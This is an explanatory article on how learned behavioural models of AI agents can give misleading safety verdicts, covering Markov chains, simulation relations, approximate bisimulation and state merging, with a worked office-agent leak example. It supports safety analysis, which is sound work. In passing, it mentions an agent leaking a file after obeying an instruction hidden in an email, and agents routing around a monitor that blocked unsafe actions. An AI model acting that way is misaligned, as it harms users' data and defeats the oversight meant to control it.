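# How learned behavioural models of AI systems can mislead safety analysis

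## What a learned behavioural model is and how a safety verdict is read from it

A learned behavioural model is a small mathematical description of how an AI system behaves. An analyst records the system on many occasions, fits the model to the recordings, and then checks the model for safety in place of the system. The approach comes from formal verification, the part of computer science that tries to prove or refute statements about everything a program can do. Researchers have used it on vehicles, industrial controllers and, lately, agents, which are programs in which a large language model (LLM) decides which tools to call and in what order. The approach is not limited to machines. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2025) describes models of the same kind learned from the logs of an app with thousands of users and from transcripts of the US Supreme Court.

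The system is the AI system whose safety is in question, together with the environment it acts in. The learned model is a small model that stands in for the system. A computer checks the learned model, not the system, so the result holds for the system only if the two agree on the behaviour that matters.

### Why analysts check a model in place of the system

An engineer can model an airbag or a pacemaker by hand from its design, but an LLM agent has no such design. Its choices come from billions of numerical weights that nobody can read as a list of rules. In *ATLAS*, Lopez-Miguel, Bartocci and colleagues (2026) call modelling these decisions by hand "practically infeasible" and use recorded runs instead. They group the raw actions and observations into broader categories, and a program learns a model from the result. One of their models was learned from only 20 runs.

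Checking every possible run of an agent directly, instead of modelling its behaviour, is infeasible. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, explains why. At each step a language model picks one of roughly 100,000 tokens (word fragments), so ten tokens allow $10^{50}$ outputs, and the number of states to examine grows exponentially with the length of the plan. The verified systems in the survey handle plans of 5 to 30 actions, while repairing a fault in a real software project can take more than 100.

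A learned model is tiny by comparison. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduced twelve public collections of agent recordings to models with between 7 and 43 states each. A computer can quickly search all 43 states.

A model can also reduce the cost of running the system and answer questions that running it leaves open. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) gives the example of a financial company whose refund agent succeeds on 72% of benchmark tasks. The company wants to know how reliable the agent would be with a larger budget of steps or with a backup search tool. The 72% figure doesn't answer either question, and running the benchmark again for every such question gets expensive. With a fitted model, the company can change a number and recompute. This helps most with questions about the long run. A recording that stops after 50 steps contains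 nothing about step 51, but with a finite model, a computer can work out whether a run would *ever* reach a bad state.

### The parts of a learned model

A behavioural model is learned from traces, which are recorded sequences of states, actions or outputs, each from one run of the system. For an agent that works with email and documents, a trace might be "receive request, search folder, open file, write reply, stop".

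Raw traces are too detailed for counting, since hardly any two runs produce the same text. The analyst therefore needs a state abstraction, a rule that maps each detailed situation of the system to one of the learned model's few states. One common rule uses a handful of yes/no questions (is a sensitive file open? has anything gone to an outside address?), with one state for each combination of answers. Another uses only the last action. Cho and colleagues do this, so all histories ending in "search" become a single state. They also delete any transition that occurs only once in the whole collection, unless it is the only way out of its state. This is reasonable for their aims, which are to predict an agent's next step and to flag runs that are likely to fail. It would be a serious flaw in a safety check, because the deleted transition may be the only recorded catastrophe.

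Once the traces are sequences over a few states, the analyst can fit several kinds of model to them.

A Markov chain is a finite set of states with a probability $P(s,s')$ for each step from a state $s$ to a next state $s'$. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1, and they depend on the current state and on nothing else. This is the Markov property: given the current state, earlier history does not change what happens next. Fitting the chain is mostly counting. If the traces leave state $s$ a total of $n(s)$ times, and $n(s,s')$ of those steps go to $s'$, the estimate is

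$$\hat P(s,s') = \frac{n(s,s')}{n(s)}.$$

For example, *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a household agent in the kitchen with the stove off has a 16.85% chance of switching it on in the next step, because the agent did so in 31 of the 184 recorded steps from that state.

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a Markov chain with a choice of action in each state. Each action available in a state has its own set of probabilities for the next state. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a small grid. In one square the robot can go east or southeast, and if it chooses east, it moves with probability 0.6 and stays put with probability 0.4. A strategy is a rule for choosing actions. Once a strategy is fixed, only chance is left, so the analyst can compute probabilities as for a Markov chain.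 Without a fixed strategy, the analyst can still compute the worst case, which is the highest probability of hitting a hazard under any strategy.

An automaton is a finite-state machine that specifies which sequences of inputs and outputs are possible, without giving their probabilities. A checker searches it for a path into an unsafe state and returns any it finds as a counterexample. If there is none, the automaton is safe, but this carries over to the system only when the automaton is an over-approximation, a model that allows everything the system can do and perhaps more. Analysts can learn automata from stored traces or by querying the system. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021) outlines the querying method, in which a learning program checks whether the system accepts a given sequence. After enough of these queries, the program proposes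 an automaton and checks whether it matches the system. If not, the program receives a sequence on which the two differ and uses it to build a better candidate.

A surrogate is a fast approximation of a slow system or simulator. The analyst fits it to the original's input and output data. If a driving simulator needs minutes per scenario, a surrogate that predicts the outcome in a millisecond lets the analyst try millions of scenarios.

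What remains is the thing to check. A safety property is the requirement that something bad never happens: the analyst labels some states unsafe and requires that no run enter one of them. Temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events, has a compact notation for this. $F\,\textit{unsafe}$ reads "eventually unsafe", and $G\,\neg\textit{unsafe}$ reads "always not unsafe". Every run satisfies exactly one of the two, so

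$$\Pr(G\,\neg\textit{unsafe}) = 1 - \Pr(F\,\textit{unsafe}).$$

The probability that a run ever enters an unsafe state, $\Pr(F\,\textit{unsafe})$, is the reachability probability. Most numerical safety verdicts come down to it.

### An office agent, worked through

Suppose a company runs an office agent 1,000 times on typical requests. In 800 runs the agent finishes without opening a sensitive file. In the other 200 it opens one, and 2 of those runs end with the file's contents leaking to someone outside the company.

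The analyst chooses four states: Working, File open, Finished and Leak. Every run starts in Working. Finished and Leak are end states, so a run that enters either one stays there. The counts give a probability of 200/1,000 = 0.2 for the step from Working to File open, and 2/200 = 0.01 for the step from File open to Leak. The other two probabilities follow, since the probabilities of the steps out of each state must add up to 1.

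```
               0.8
  Working ------------> Finished
     |                      ^
     | 0.2                  | 0.99
     v                      |
  File open ----------------+
     |
     | 0.01
     v
   Leak
```

Probabilistic model checking means computing the exact probability that a given probabilistic model satisfies a stated property. The best-known programs for it are PRISM and Storm. The analyst gives the program the chain and a query, here $P_{=?}[F\,\textit{leak}]$, "what is the probability that a run ever reaches Leak?" Write $x_s$ for that probability when the run is currently in state $s$. It is 1 in Leak and 0 in Finished. In any other state it is the average over the possible next states, weighted by the transition probabilities:

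$$x_{\text{open}} = 0.01 \cdot 1 + 0.99 \cdot 0 = 0.01$$

$$x_{\text{working}} = 0.2 \cdot x_{\text{open}} + 0.8 \cdot 0 = 0.002$$

So the leak probability is 0.002, or 2 runs in 1,000. To turn this into a verdict, the analyst needs a limit. Kwiatkowska and colleagues point out that technical standards for safety-critical systems set acceptable failure probabilities, called safety integrity levels. If the company's limit is 0.005, the program reports that the chain meets the requirement.

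With four states and no loops, anyone can do this on the back of an envelope. Loops are what make the software worthwhile. Suppose that half of the runs that get past an open file without a leak go back to Working, and only the other half finish. Now each unknown depends on the other:

$$x_{\text{open}} = 0.01 + 0.495\,x_{\text{working}}, \qquad x_{\text{working}} = 0.2\,x_{\text{open}},$$

which gives $x_{\text{working}} = 0.002/0.901 \approx 0.0022$. A chain with thousands of states gives thousands of such equations.

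There is a general solution in matrix form, which *Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses for the probability that an agent succeeds. Let $Q$ hold the probabilities of steps among the states in which the run is still going, and let $r$ hold the probability of stepping from each of them straight into the end state of interest. Then

$$x = (I-Q)^{-1}\,r.$$

The entries of $(I-Q)^{-1}$ are expected numbers of visits. In the original office chain, a run that starts in Working visits File open 0.2 times on average, and each visit has a 0.01 chance of a leak, so the probability of a leak is again 0.002.

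For large models most tools use value iteration, as Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain in their 2021 review. The program starts with 1 for Leak and 0 everywhere else, and applies the averaging rule over and over until the numbers settle. In the office chain, File open gets 0.01 in the first round, Working gets 0.002 in the second, and nothing changes after that. Stopping after $k$ rounds gives the probability of a leak within $k$ steps. (In general the method only approaches the true value, so some versions also bound the remaining error.)

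The analyst can also use the chain to estimate the effect of untested changes. If a new access rule halved the rate at which the agent opens sensitive files, the leak probability would fall to 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001, provided the agent behaves as before once a file is open. Under the old rules, the probability of at least one leak over 500 independent runs is $1 - 0.998^{500} \approx 0.63$, which may affect whether the company accepts a leak probability of 0.002 per run.

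### Counting without a model

Statistical model checking can produce the same number without a learned model, by running the system many times and counting how often the property holds. *PAC Model Checking of Black-Box Continuous-Time Dynamical Systems* (2020) contrasts such methods, which sample the system itself, with its own method, which checks a model learned from data. For the office agent, the count is 2 leaks in 1,000 runs, or 0.002. This matches the chain's result because 200/1,000 × 2/200 = 2/1,000. All the chain's evidence about leaks comes from those 1,000 runs, but its added assumptions, above all the Markov property, make it possible to answer questions about new access rules and long horizons.

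Plain counting also makes it easier to see how little evidence there is. A standard 95% confidence interval for 2 events in 1,000 runs goes from about 0.0002 to 0.007, which includes the company's limit of 0.005. The favourable verdict was correct for the chain, but the data are not enough to show whether the system meets the limit.

More runs would narrow the interval, but rare events require a great many. *Cross-entropy optimisation of importance sampling parameters for statistical model checking* (2012) states that statistical model checking may be the only feasible method for many complex systems, but that rare events are hard to observe and their probabilities hard to bound. Learning a chain first does not solve this problem, because the chain's probabilities come from the same sort of recordings.

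### Four ways the verdict can be wrong

The step from the chain to 0.002 is plain arithmetic. Whether 0.002 is also true of the system is a separate question, and the answer can be no for four reasons:

1. The behaviour was never in the recordings. Even if the true leak rate is 0.002, about one batch of 1,000 runs in seven contains no leak at all, and the fitted leak probability is then zero.
2. The state abstraction merged different histories into one state. File open covers an agent that opened the file because an employee asked and an agent that obeyed an instruction hidden in an incoming email, and the average of 0.01 may be wrong for both.
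3. Small estimation errors grew. Where a chain has loops, a run can pass the same doubtful transition again and again, so that a slight error there becomes a large error in the reachability probability.
4. The system behaves differently in use than it did during recording. The developer may have updated the language model since, or the requests may now come from someone who wants the file.

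## Which conclusions carry over from the model to the system

Before recording anything, the analyst has to decide what the learned model is for. The analyst could use the office chain to look for leaks, to argue that leaks cannot happen, to estimate how often they happen, or to raise an alarm while the agent is working. Each use requires a different kind of agreement between the learned model and the system, so a model that is good enough for one use can be worthless for another.

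### When "never unsafe" carries over

A proof that nothing bad can happen needs an over-approximation, a model that allows everything the system can do. Computer scientists make this precise with a simulation relation, which pairs states of the system with states of the model. Write $s \mathrel{R} m$ if the model state $m$ is a partner of the system state $s$. Then $R$ is a simulation relation if three conditions hold:

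1. Every starting state of the system has a partner among the model's starting states.
2. If $s \mathrel{R} m$ and $s$ is unsafe, then $m$ carries the label "unsafe" too.
3. If $s \mathrel{R} m$ and the system can step from $s$ to $s'$, then the model can step from $m$ to some $m'$ with $s' \mathrel{R} m'$.

Take any run of the system, $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_k$. The first condition gives $s_0$ a partner $m_0$ in the model, and the third gives the later states partners $m_1, \dots, m_k$, one step at a time. The model therefore has a path $m_0, m_1, \dots, m_k$ that matches the run state by state. *Invariant Checking for SMT-based Systems with Quantifiers* (2024) summarises this as "simulation preserves reachability". If the run ends in an unsafe state, so does the path. So if a checker searches the whole model and finds no path to an unsafe state, the system has no unsafe run.

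The argument does not work backwards. The model may have paths that shadow no run of the system, and one of these may lead to an unsafe state. The checker then returns a spurious counterexample, one that the system cannot reproduce. Coarser models produce more of them. *SceneChecker* (2020), a tool for verifying vehicle scenarios, merges similar modes of operation into one, and the merged mode inherits the unsafe regions of all its members. The more modes it merges, the larger the unsafe region and the likelier a false hit. (Analysts usually respond by splitting the states responsible and checking again.)

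An analyst who knows a system's equations can build an over-approximation directly from them. Peper, Kapadia and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Guide to Building Conservative Discrete Abstractions of Cyber-Physical Systems*, use a small vehicle that moves at 5 units per second and must stay at least 5 units from an obstacle. They divide each of its two position coordinates and its heading into ten intervals, which gives 1,000 cells. For each cell, they compute a box containing every position and heading the vehicle could have half a second later, and they add a transition to every cell the box touches. The resulting model includes every transition the vehicle can make, along with some that it cannot.

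Peper and colleagues also list four mistakes that inexperienced modellers tend to make, each of which breaks the proof. The cells may not cover every situation the system can be in. The model may lack transitions that the system can take. The modeller may prune odd-looking behaviour without showing that this is harmless. The safety property may change its meaning in translation, for instance when a cell that is partly unsafe is labelled "safe". Deleting every transition that occurs only once in the traces, as Cho and colleagues do for other purposes, is an example of the third mistake.

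### When a counterexample carries over

An under-approximation allows only things the system can do, so the system can match every step the model takes. Any path to an unsafe state in the model is therefore a real failure of the system. The absence of such a path is little evidence that the system is safe, because the system may fail in ways the model leaves out.

If the same pairing works in both directions, the model and the system are bisimilar, so both proofs and counterexamples carry over. *Predicate Abstraction with Under-approximation Refinement* describes a search that starts from an under-approximation and keeps adding distinctions between states. If a round needs no new distinctions, the model is bisimilar to the reachable part of the program. The search works because it can run the program's own transitions and check whether the model represents each one exactly.

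### Why a model learned from traces is usually neither

The simplest under-approximation is the set of traces itself. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) describes a standard family of learning algorithms that start from this set. The algorithm arranges all recorded runs in a tree, with one node for each beginning of a run, so every path in the tree is something the system did. It then merges nodes that end in the same observation and seem to have similar futures. After the first merge, the model can contain paths that nobody recorded.

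Suppose that the office agent produced two kinds of run, and that the learned model has one state per action:

```
Recorded:  open sensitive file --> write reply --> send inside
           open public file    --> write reply --> send outside

Learned:   open sensitive file --+                 +--> send inside
                                 +--> write reply -+
           open public file    --+                 +--> send outside
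```

The learned model has four paths, two of which do not appear in the recorded runs. One of these new paths opens a sensitive file and sends a reply outside, which the checker reports as a leak. If an access rule prevents this in the real system, the counterexample is spurious. The agent might also forward a sensitive file without writing a reply, when an incoming email contains a hidden instruction to do so. If none of the recorded runs included such an email, the model lacks that step and the checker misses the leak. Neither the model's proofs nor its counterexamples therefore carry over to the system without further evidence.

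(A new path may also be real behaviour that the recordings happened to miss. This is the reason for merging states in the first place, but the model alone does not show which new paths are real.)

Recording more traces does not reliably fill the gaps in a learned model. In *Active Learning of Abstract System Models from Traces using Model Checking*, Jeppu, Melham and Kroening (2021) ran small control programs, such as a traffic light and a vending machine, on a million random inputs each and learned an automaton from the traces. In half of the cases where the learner produced a model, the model lacked some of the program's behaviour. Most of these programs have correct models with fewer than ten states.

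Their own method does produce an over-approximation, but it needs the source code. It extracts conditions from each candidate automaton, roughly of the form "if the program has just done something that leads into this state, its next step matches one of the state's outgoing transitions". A software checker tests each condition against the code. When a condition fails, the checker supplies the missing step, and the method adds it to the traces for the next round. When all conditions hold, the automaton simulates the program. Most of the benchmarks finished within an hour, though a few were still incomplete after ten hours. No current checker can establish such conditions for the weights of an LLM agent.

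### What carries over when the model has probabilities

Simulation relations also exist for probabilistic models. Chadha and Viswanathan (2008), in *A Counterexample Guided Abstraction-Refinement Framework for Markov Decision Processes*, require that for every choice the system has in a state, the partner state in the model has a choice that makes every relevant outcome at least as likely. Then, if the model reaches unsafe states with probability at most $p$ under every strategy, so does the system.

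A fitted Markov chain doesn't meet this requirement, because its estimates are as likely to be too low as too high. The usual remedy is to replace each estimate with a range. *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, a survey by Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026), describes such models as interval Markov chains. Suppose the analyst could show that the office agent opens a sensitive file in at most 25% of runs, that at most 3% of those runs leak, and that leaks happen no other way. The leak probability is then at most 0.25 × 0.03 = 0.0075. This bound is weaker than the fitted chain's estimate of 0.002 and above the company's limit of 0.005, but it holds for the system.

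The ranges are difficult to establish. *Data-Driven Factored Abstractions of Stochastic Systems* (2026) uses a similar relation to turn a result on a data-driven model into a guaranteed minimum probability that the real system meets its requirement. The guarantee depends on a proof that the relation holds for the model built, and most of the effort goes into constructing sets of possible probabilities wide enough for the relation to hold.

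### Four uses and what each needs

| Use of the learned model | What the model supplies | What the analyst needs before relying on it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | Candidate paths to an unsafe state | A replay of each candidate on the system |
| Ruling failures out | A proof that no path is unsafe | A proof that the model includes all behaviour of the system |
| Estimating a failure probability | A number | An error bound smaller than that number |
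| Warning at run time | An alarm when a run enters a risky state | Detection and false-alarm rates measured on fresh runs |

The first use is the least affected by errors in the model, because the analyst can check the result on the agent. The office chain has a path from Working through File open to Leak, and the analyst can try to reproduce it by giving the agent the same emails and files again. The agent behaves randomly, so a few failed replays don't show that the counterexample is spurious. If an open file leads to a leak 1% of the time, 50 replays from that point have a 60% chance of showing no leak, and it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one. A single leak shows that the failure is real. A replay can't confirm a claim about frequency, such as "the leak probability is above 0.001". Chadha and Viswanathan show that the evidence for such a claim is in general a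 small probabilistic model of its own, and that a finite list of runs is not always enough.

The fitted office chain can't rule out failures, because if the sampled runs had contained no leak, it would have "proved" the agent safe. A different model could support a proof. Suppose all outgoing mail passes through a gateway, an ordinary program that blocks sensitive attachments. The analyst can model the gateway from its code and let the agent do anything at any step. This over-approximates the agent very coarsely, but if no sensitive attachment gets out even then, the conclusion holds whatever the language model does. It doesn't cover an agent that retypes the contents into the body of an email, unless the gateway checks for that too.

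The office data are not precise enough for the third row, because the possible error is larger than the estimate of 0.002. Reducing the margin of error to 0.001 in either direction would take roughly 7,700 runs. Learning a chain may give a less accurate estimate than counting. Wang and colleagues compared the two approaches, with equal time for each, on benchmark systems whose true probabilities they knew. Statistical model checking, which counts outcomes in runs of the system itself, was significantly more accurate. In one benchmark, the event was so rare that its estimated probability in the learned models was 0.

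A simple warning rule based on the chain is to raise an alarm whenever a sensitive file is open. On the original 1,000 runs, this rule catches both leaks but also interrupts 198 of the 998 harmless runs, a false-alarm rate of about 20%, and only one alarm in a hundred is justified. These figures probably make the model look better than it is, because they come from the runs used to build it, and two leaks are far too few to establish a detection rate. The rates may also change once alarms start to block actions. Dantas and colleagues report a study of tool-using agents in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes.

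### What a small tolerance means over a long run

Exact matching is hard to achieve with a model fitted to data, so researchers have developed versions that allow a small error, $\varepsilon$. The meaning of $\varepsilon$ depends heavily on whether it measures a distance or a probability.

For physical systems, the gap between model and system is usually measured as a distance. In an $\varepsilon$-approximate simulation, as *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees* (2026) explains, the outputs of partner states, such as a vehicle's position, may differ by at most $\varepsilon$. Partners must remain partners after every step, so the gap stays within $\varepsilon$ however long the run is. The analyst compensates by enlarging the unsafe region by $\varepsilon$. If the vehicle must stay at least 5 units from an obstacle and $\varepsilon$ is 0.3, the analyst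 checks that it stays at least 5.3 units away in the model.

A safety proof needs a forward relation, in which the model approximately matches every step of the system. *$S^3$* (2026) distinguishes this from a reverse relation, in which the system approximately matches every step of the model. With a learned model, the forward relation may hold only with a certain confidence. In *Verification of Unknown Dynamical Systems via Autoencoder Latent Space* (2025), that confidence is $1-\delta$, so there is a chance of up to $\delta$ that an unsafe state of the system has no corresponding unsafe state in the model.

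With probabilities, the error accumulates. Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, call two states $\varepsilon$-bisimilar if they have the same labels and each can imitate the other's next step up to a probability of $\varepsilon$: if one state enters some set of states with probability $p$, the other enters a matching set with probability at least $p-\varepsilon$. They prove that the probability of any event decided within $k$ steps then differs by at most

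$$1-(1-\varepsilon)^k \le k\varepsilon,$$

and that no smaller bound holds in general. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.001, which sounds strict. After 50 steps the permitted difference is about 0.05, and after 1,000 steps it is 0.63. Even in the office chain, where a leak takes only two steps, the difference can be almost 0.002. The model's estimate is itself 0.002, so the true leak probability could be anywhere from about 0 to 0.004.

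Without a limit on the number of steps, the tolerance may guarantee nothing. An agent that never leaks is $\varepsilon$-bisimilar to one that leaks with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step and otherwise behaves the same, since each step differs by only $\varepsilon$. Yet over an unlimited run, the first leaks with probability 0 and the second with probability 1. *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (Spork, Baier and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with three states whose probabilities of ever reaching a goal are 0, 1/2 and 1, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero.

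They also present a repair from earlier work in control theory, which gives a separate label to exactly those states from which failure is impossible, so that none of them can be the partner of a state that might still fail. If $N$ is the number of steps until a run either fails or enters a state with that label, the two failure probabilities differ by at most $\varepsilon \cdot \mathbb{E}(N)$, where $\mathbb{E}(N)$ is the average of $N$. In the office chain, a run takes 1.2 steps on average to reach Leak or Finished, so with $\varepsilon = 0.001$ the difference is at most 0.0012. The true leak probability is therefore at most 0.0032, which is below the company's limit.

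This is a much better bound, but it assumes the analyst knows which states of the system are safe forever. In a learned chain, a state looks safe forever if no recorded run went from it to a failure, so the same gap in the evidence remains.

(The bounds can also be too pessimistic. *Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulation for Continuous-Time Markov Chains* (2025) notes that a bound of the first kind approaches 1 as time goes on, while the real difference is usually much smaller.)

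### The dispute over proofs about models

Those who favour learned models argue that there is often no alternative. Samari and colleagues write that accurate models of complex systems are often unavailable, and that the available ones tend to be either too simplified or too complicated to use. Wang and colleagues studied, among other systems, a water treatment plant, which nobody can restart thousands of times to count failures. They regard learning as the only way to get a model of the plant. From one long recording, they learned models that predicted the readings of three of its sensors on another day with an average accuracy of at least 0.97. Models this accurate are useful for simulation and testing, but they can still miss every rare failure.

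*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) proposes building AI systems around a safety specification, a world model (a mathematical description of the system's surroundings) and a verifier, which produces a proof that the AI meets the specification "relative to the world model". *Algebraic World Model* (2026) does something like this on a small scale. Its program explores puzzle environments, infers their rules and states them in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. It can then prove that a goal is unreachable, even by sequences of actions it never tried. If such a proof turns out to be wrong about the environment, one of the stated rules must be wrong, and further exploration can correct it. A neural network's wrong prediction can't be traced in this way, because the network has no stated rules to check.

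The standard objection to proofs that rely on a world model is that someone still has to show that the model matches the world. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit", and would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong. *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* likewise urges extreme scepticism towards claims that such methods will give strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term.

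*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026) argues that certifying a model as complete would require showing that it includes every condition in the world that could affect the outcome. Testing can't show this, because some conditions are unknown or arise only after deployment. A formal description of the world can't either, because it is another model. Formal work can narrow the gap between model and world and make assumptions explicit, but it can close the gap only when people set explicit limits on both what they want and the part of the world they are considering.

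Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI concede some of this. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* answers objections including "You can't get a good enough world model", but it claims only that the approach deserves serious investment, not that it would solve all of AI risk.

Both sides accept that a proof holds only relative to its model. They disagree about whether checking the model is easier than checking the system, and the answer depends on the case. Checking the model is easier for the mail gateway, which is a short program with known inputs. The puzzles in *Algebraic World Model* are also well suited to this approach because their actions are discrete and their feedback is immediate and visible. The paper leaves hidden state, delayed feedback and randomness to future work. An office agent has to deal with all three, and it also reads emails from strangers. The objection is right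 for a chain fitted to that agent's traces, because showing that the chain includes everything the agent might do is at least as hard as answering the original safety question.

More modest claims are still possible. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) recommends that a safety claim state the domain, threat condition, time horizon and version for which it was tested. For the office agent, such a claim could be that in 1,000 runs on typical requests, with no hostile emails and the language model as it was at the time of recording, 2 leaked a file before finishing.

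## Choosing the states and what merging them hides

Before fitting the model, the analyst has to decide which situations of the system count as the same state. The learned model then assigns every situation in a state the same probabilities for what happens afterwards. If the agent behaves differently in two of them, the fitted probabilities can be wrong for both, and recording more runs does not correct the error.

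### Where the states come from

Many analysts define states with predicates, the yes/no questions introduced earlier. In *ProbGuard*, domain experts choose the questions. Ten questions give at most $2^{10}$ = 1,024 states, even if the raw recordings contain decimal numbers that rarely repeat. But the model can't represent a distinction that the questions don't cover.

Leaving out a question can badly distort the result. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2016), in *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement*, learned models of 13 benchmark configurations using a single question, whether the event of interest had happened yet. In every model, the event had a probability of 1, while the true values lay between 0.09 and 0.64. One of the benchmarks, a protocol for anonymous web browsing, shows why. Its first model had a state for "not yet", from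 which a run moved to "happened" with probability 0.002 at each step. The model had no state for runs that had finished, so every run continued until the event happened, which made the event's probability 1.

A program can also choose the states by grouping situations that look alike. Lopez-Miguel and colleagues cite a project that clusters the steps of a language model's written reasoning into the states of a Markov chain. In their own method, a language model reads all the runs and proposes categories for actions and observations. It then combines categories that mean the same thing and assigns each recorded step to a remaining category. TriCEGAR, a tool for language-model agents, gets its predicates from decision trees instead. Such methods can find distinctions that an expert would overlook, but they group situations by appearance, and a safety check needs states whose members have the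 same future. A reply drafted from a confidential file may look much like one drafted from a public file, so these methods could put both in the same state.

The remaining approach is the merging method described earlier. It directly compares what followed two recorded histories and treats them as one state if the results were statistically similar. The algorithm ALERGIA works this way.

### When merged states still form a Markov chain

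Suppose the detailed system is a Markov chain with transition probabilities $P(s,u)$, and the analyst sorts its states into blocks. The blocks form a Markov chain for every possible starting distribution exactly when any two states $s$ and $t$ in the same block $B$ satisfy

$$\sum_{u \in C} P(s,u) = \sum_{u \in C} P(t,u) \quad \text{for every block } C.$$

Two states may share a block only if they have the same total probability of moving into each block, a condition called lumpability. It is closely related to the bisimulation described earlier. Chadha and Viswanathan define bisimulation for MDPs by the same equality, but also require merged states to have the same label and matching choices.

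Nothing warns the analyst when the condition fails, because counting still produces a number. With more and more data, the estimate settles on

$$\hat P(B,C) \to \sum_{s \in B} w_s \sum_{u \in C} P(s,u),$$

where $w_s$ is the fraction of visits to block $B$ that were really visits to state $s$. This is an average over different behaviours, weighted by how often each occurred during recording. If the agent later handles more confidential work, the weights change, and so does the supposed transition probability, even though the agent has not changed at all.

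### A leak that unlimited data does not reveal

Suppose an agent reads a confidential file in 1% of runs and a public file in the other 99%. Either way, it then enters the state "drafting". It always sends the result outside the company if it read the confidential file and never does if it read the public one, so the true leak probability is 0.01.

The analyst uses the last action as the state:

```
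         0.01                          0.01
       +------> Confidential --+     +------> Sent outside
Start -+                       +-> Drafting
       +------> Public --------+     +------> Sent inside
         0.99                          0.99
```

Of all the runs that pass through Drafting, 1% go on to send something outside, so the fitted probability of that step is 0.01. To find the leak probability, the checker multiplies the probability of reading the confidential file by the probability of sending outside:

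$$0.01 \times 0.01 = 0.0001.$$

The result is too low by a factor of 100. If the company's limit is 0.005, the learned model passes even though the agent leaks at twice the permitted rate. Recording a million runs would not change the result, because every transition probability in the diagram is already exactly right as an average. The agent would leak in 10,000 of those runs, but the learned model predicts 100 leaks and 9,900 runs in which the agent sends a public file outside, which it never does.

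The relative error grows as the dangerous history gets rarer. If the agent reads a confidential file in a fraction $p$ of runs, the true leak probability is $p$ but the chain's estimate is $p^2$, which is too low by a factor of $1/p$. The chain can also overestimate the risk. If the agent sent 1% of public files outside and no confidential files, the chain's estimate of the leak probability would still be about 0.0001, although the true probability is zero.

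The repair is to add "has read confidential data" to the state, which splits Drafting in two:

```
         0.01                    1                      1
       +------> Confidential ------> Drafting (yes) ------> Sent outside
Start -+
       +------> Public ------------> Drafting (no) -------> Sent inside
         0.99                    1                      1
```

The leak probability is now 0.01 × 1 × 1 = 0.01, as it should be, because the two drafting situations no longer share a state.

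An analyst could have noticed the fault by comparing the model with the recordings. In 10,000 runs, the first chain predicts one leak, but the recordings contain about 100. Checking each state separately would not have shown this, because the chain predicts the right number of visits to every state. The analyst has to compare how often the whole dangerous path occurs, and can do this only for dangers they have thought of and that appear in the recordings.

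The first chain is better suited to the yes/no question of whether a leak can happen at all, since it contains a path from Confidential to Sent outside. Chatterjee, Chmelík and Daca (2014) point out in *CEGAR for Qualitative Analysis of Probabilistic Systems* that such yes/no analysis is robust to errors in the transition probabilities. It is not robust to missing transitions.

Adding every flag that might matter can leave too little data for each state, because each new yes/no flag can double the number of states to estimate from the same traces. Ten such flags can produce 1,024 combinations, and with 1,000 runs spread over them, many states would have no data. This is a reason to use an algorithm that keeps histories apart only where the data show a difference.

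### How ALERGIA merges histories

Carrasco and Oncina (1994), in *Learning Stochastic Regular Grammars by Means of a State Merging Method*, introduced ALERGIA, and many later learners of Markov chains build on it. Mao, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *Learning deterministic probabilistic automata from a model checking perspective*, describe a version adapted to safety checking:

1. Arrange the traces in the tree of run beginnings described earlier, and note at each node how many runs began that way.
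2. Accept the root of the tree as the model's first state. Its direct successors become candidates.
3. Take the first candidate and compare it with the accepted states. It is compatible with an accepted state if both end in the same observation and the frequencies of their next steps pass a statistical test. Every pair of successors that the same observations lead to must pass as well.
4. If the candidate is compatible with an accepted state, merge the two: redirect the transition that led to the candidate, and add its counts, and those of everything below it, to the accepted state's. If no accepted state is compatible, accept the candidate as a new state.
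5. Make the remaining successors of accepted states the new candidates, and repeat from step 3 until none are left. Then turn the counts into probabilities.

The original test uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. Suppose a certain next step followed the first history $f_1$ times out of $n_1$ visits, and the second $f_2$ times out of $n_2$. The two histories pass if

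$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1} - \frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{2}{\alpha}},$$

where $\alpha$ is a parameter that the analyst chooses. The right-hand side is the tolerance.

With 10,000 runs of the confidential-file agent, the tree has a node for "confidential, drafting" with about 100 visits and one for "public, drafting" with about 9,900. The frequency of sending outside is 1 at the first node and 0 at the second. This difference exceeds the tolerance, which is 0.15 at $\alpha = 0.05$, so ALERGIA keeps the two histories separate and finds the right model without anyone suggesting the flag.

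It can do this only because the traces record which kind of file the agent read. If the analyst had labelled both actions "read file", the two histories would be the same node of the tree, and no test could separate them. Mao and colleagues prove that their version converges to the correct model as the data grow. The proof covers only systems in which the current state and the next observation together determine the next state, and coarse labels can break that condition. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Learning probabilistic models for model checking*, warn that a learner of this type may then no longer converge, and regard finding the right level of detail as an open research problem.

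### Why rare histories are the easiest to merge

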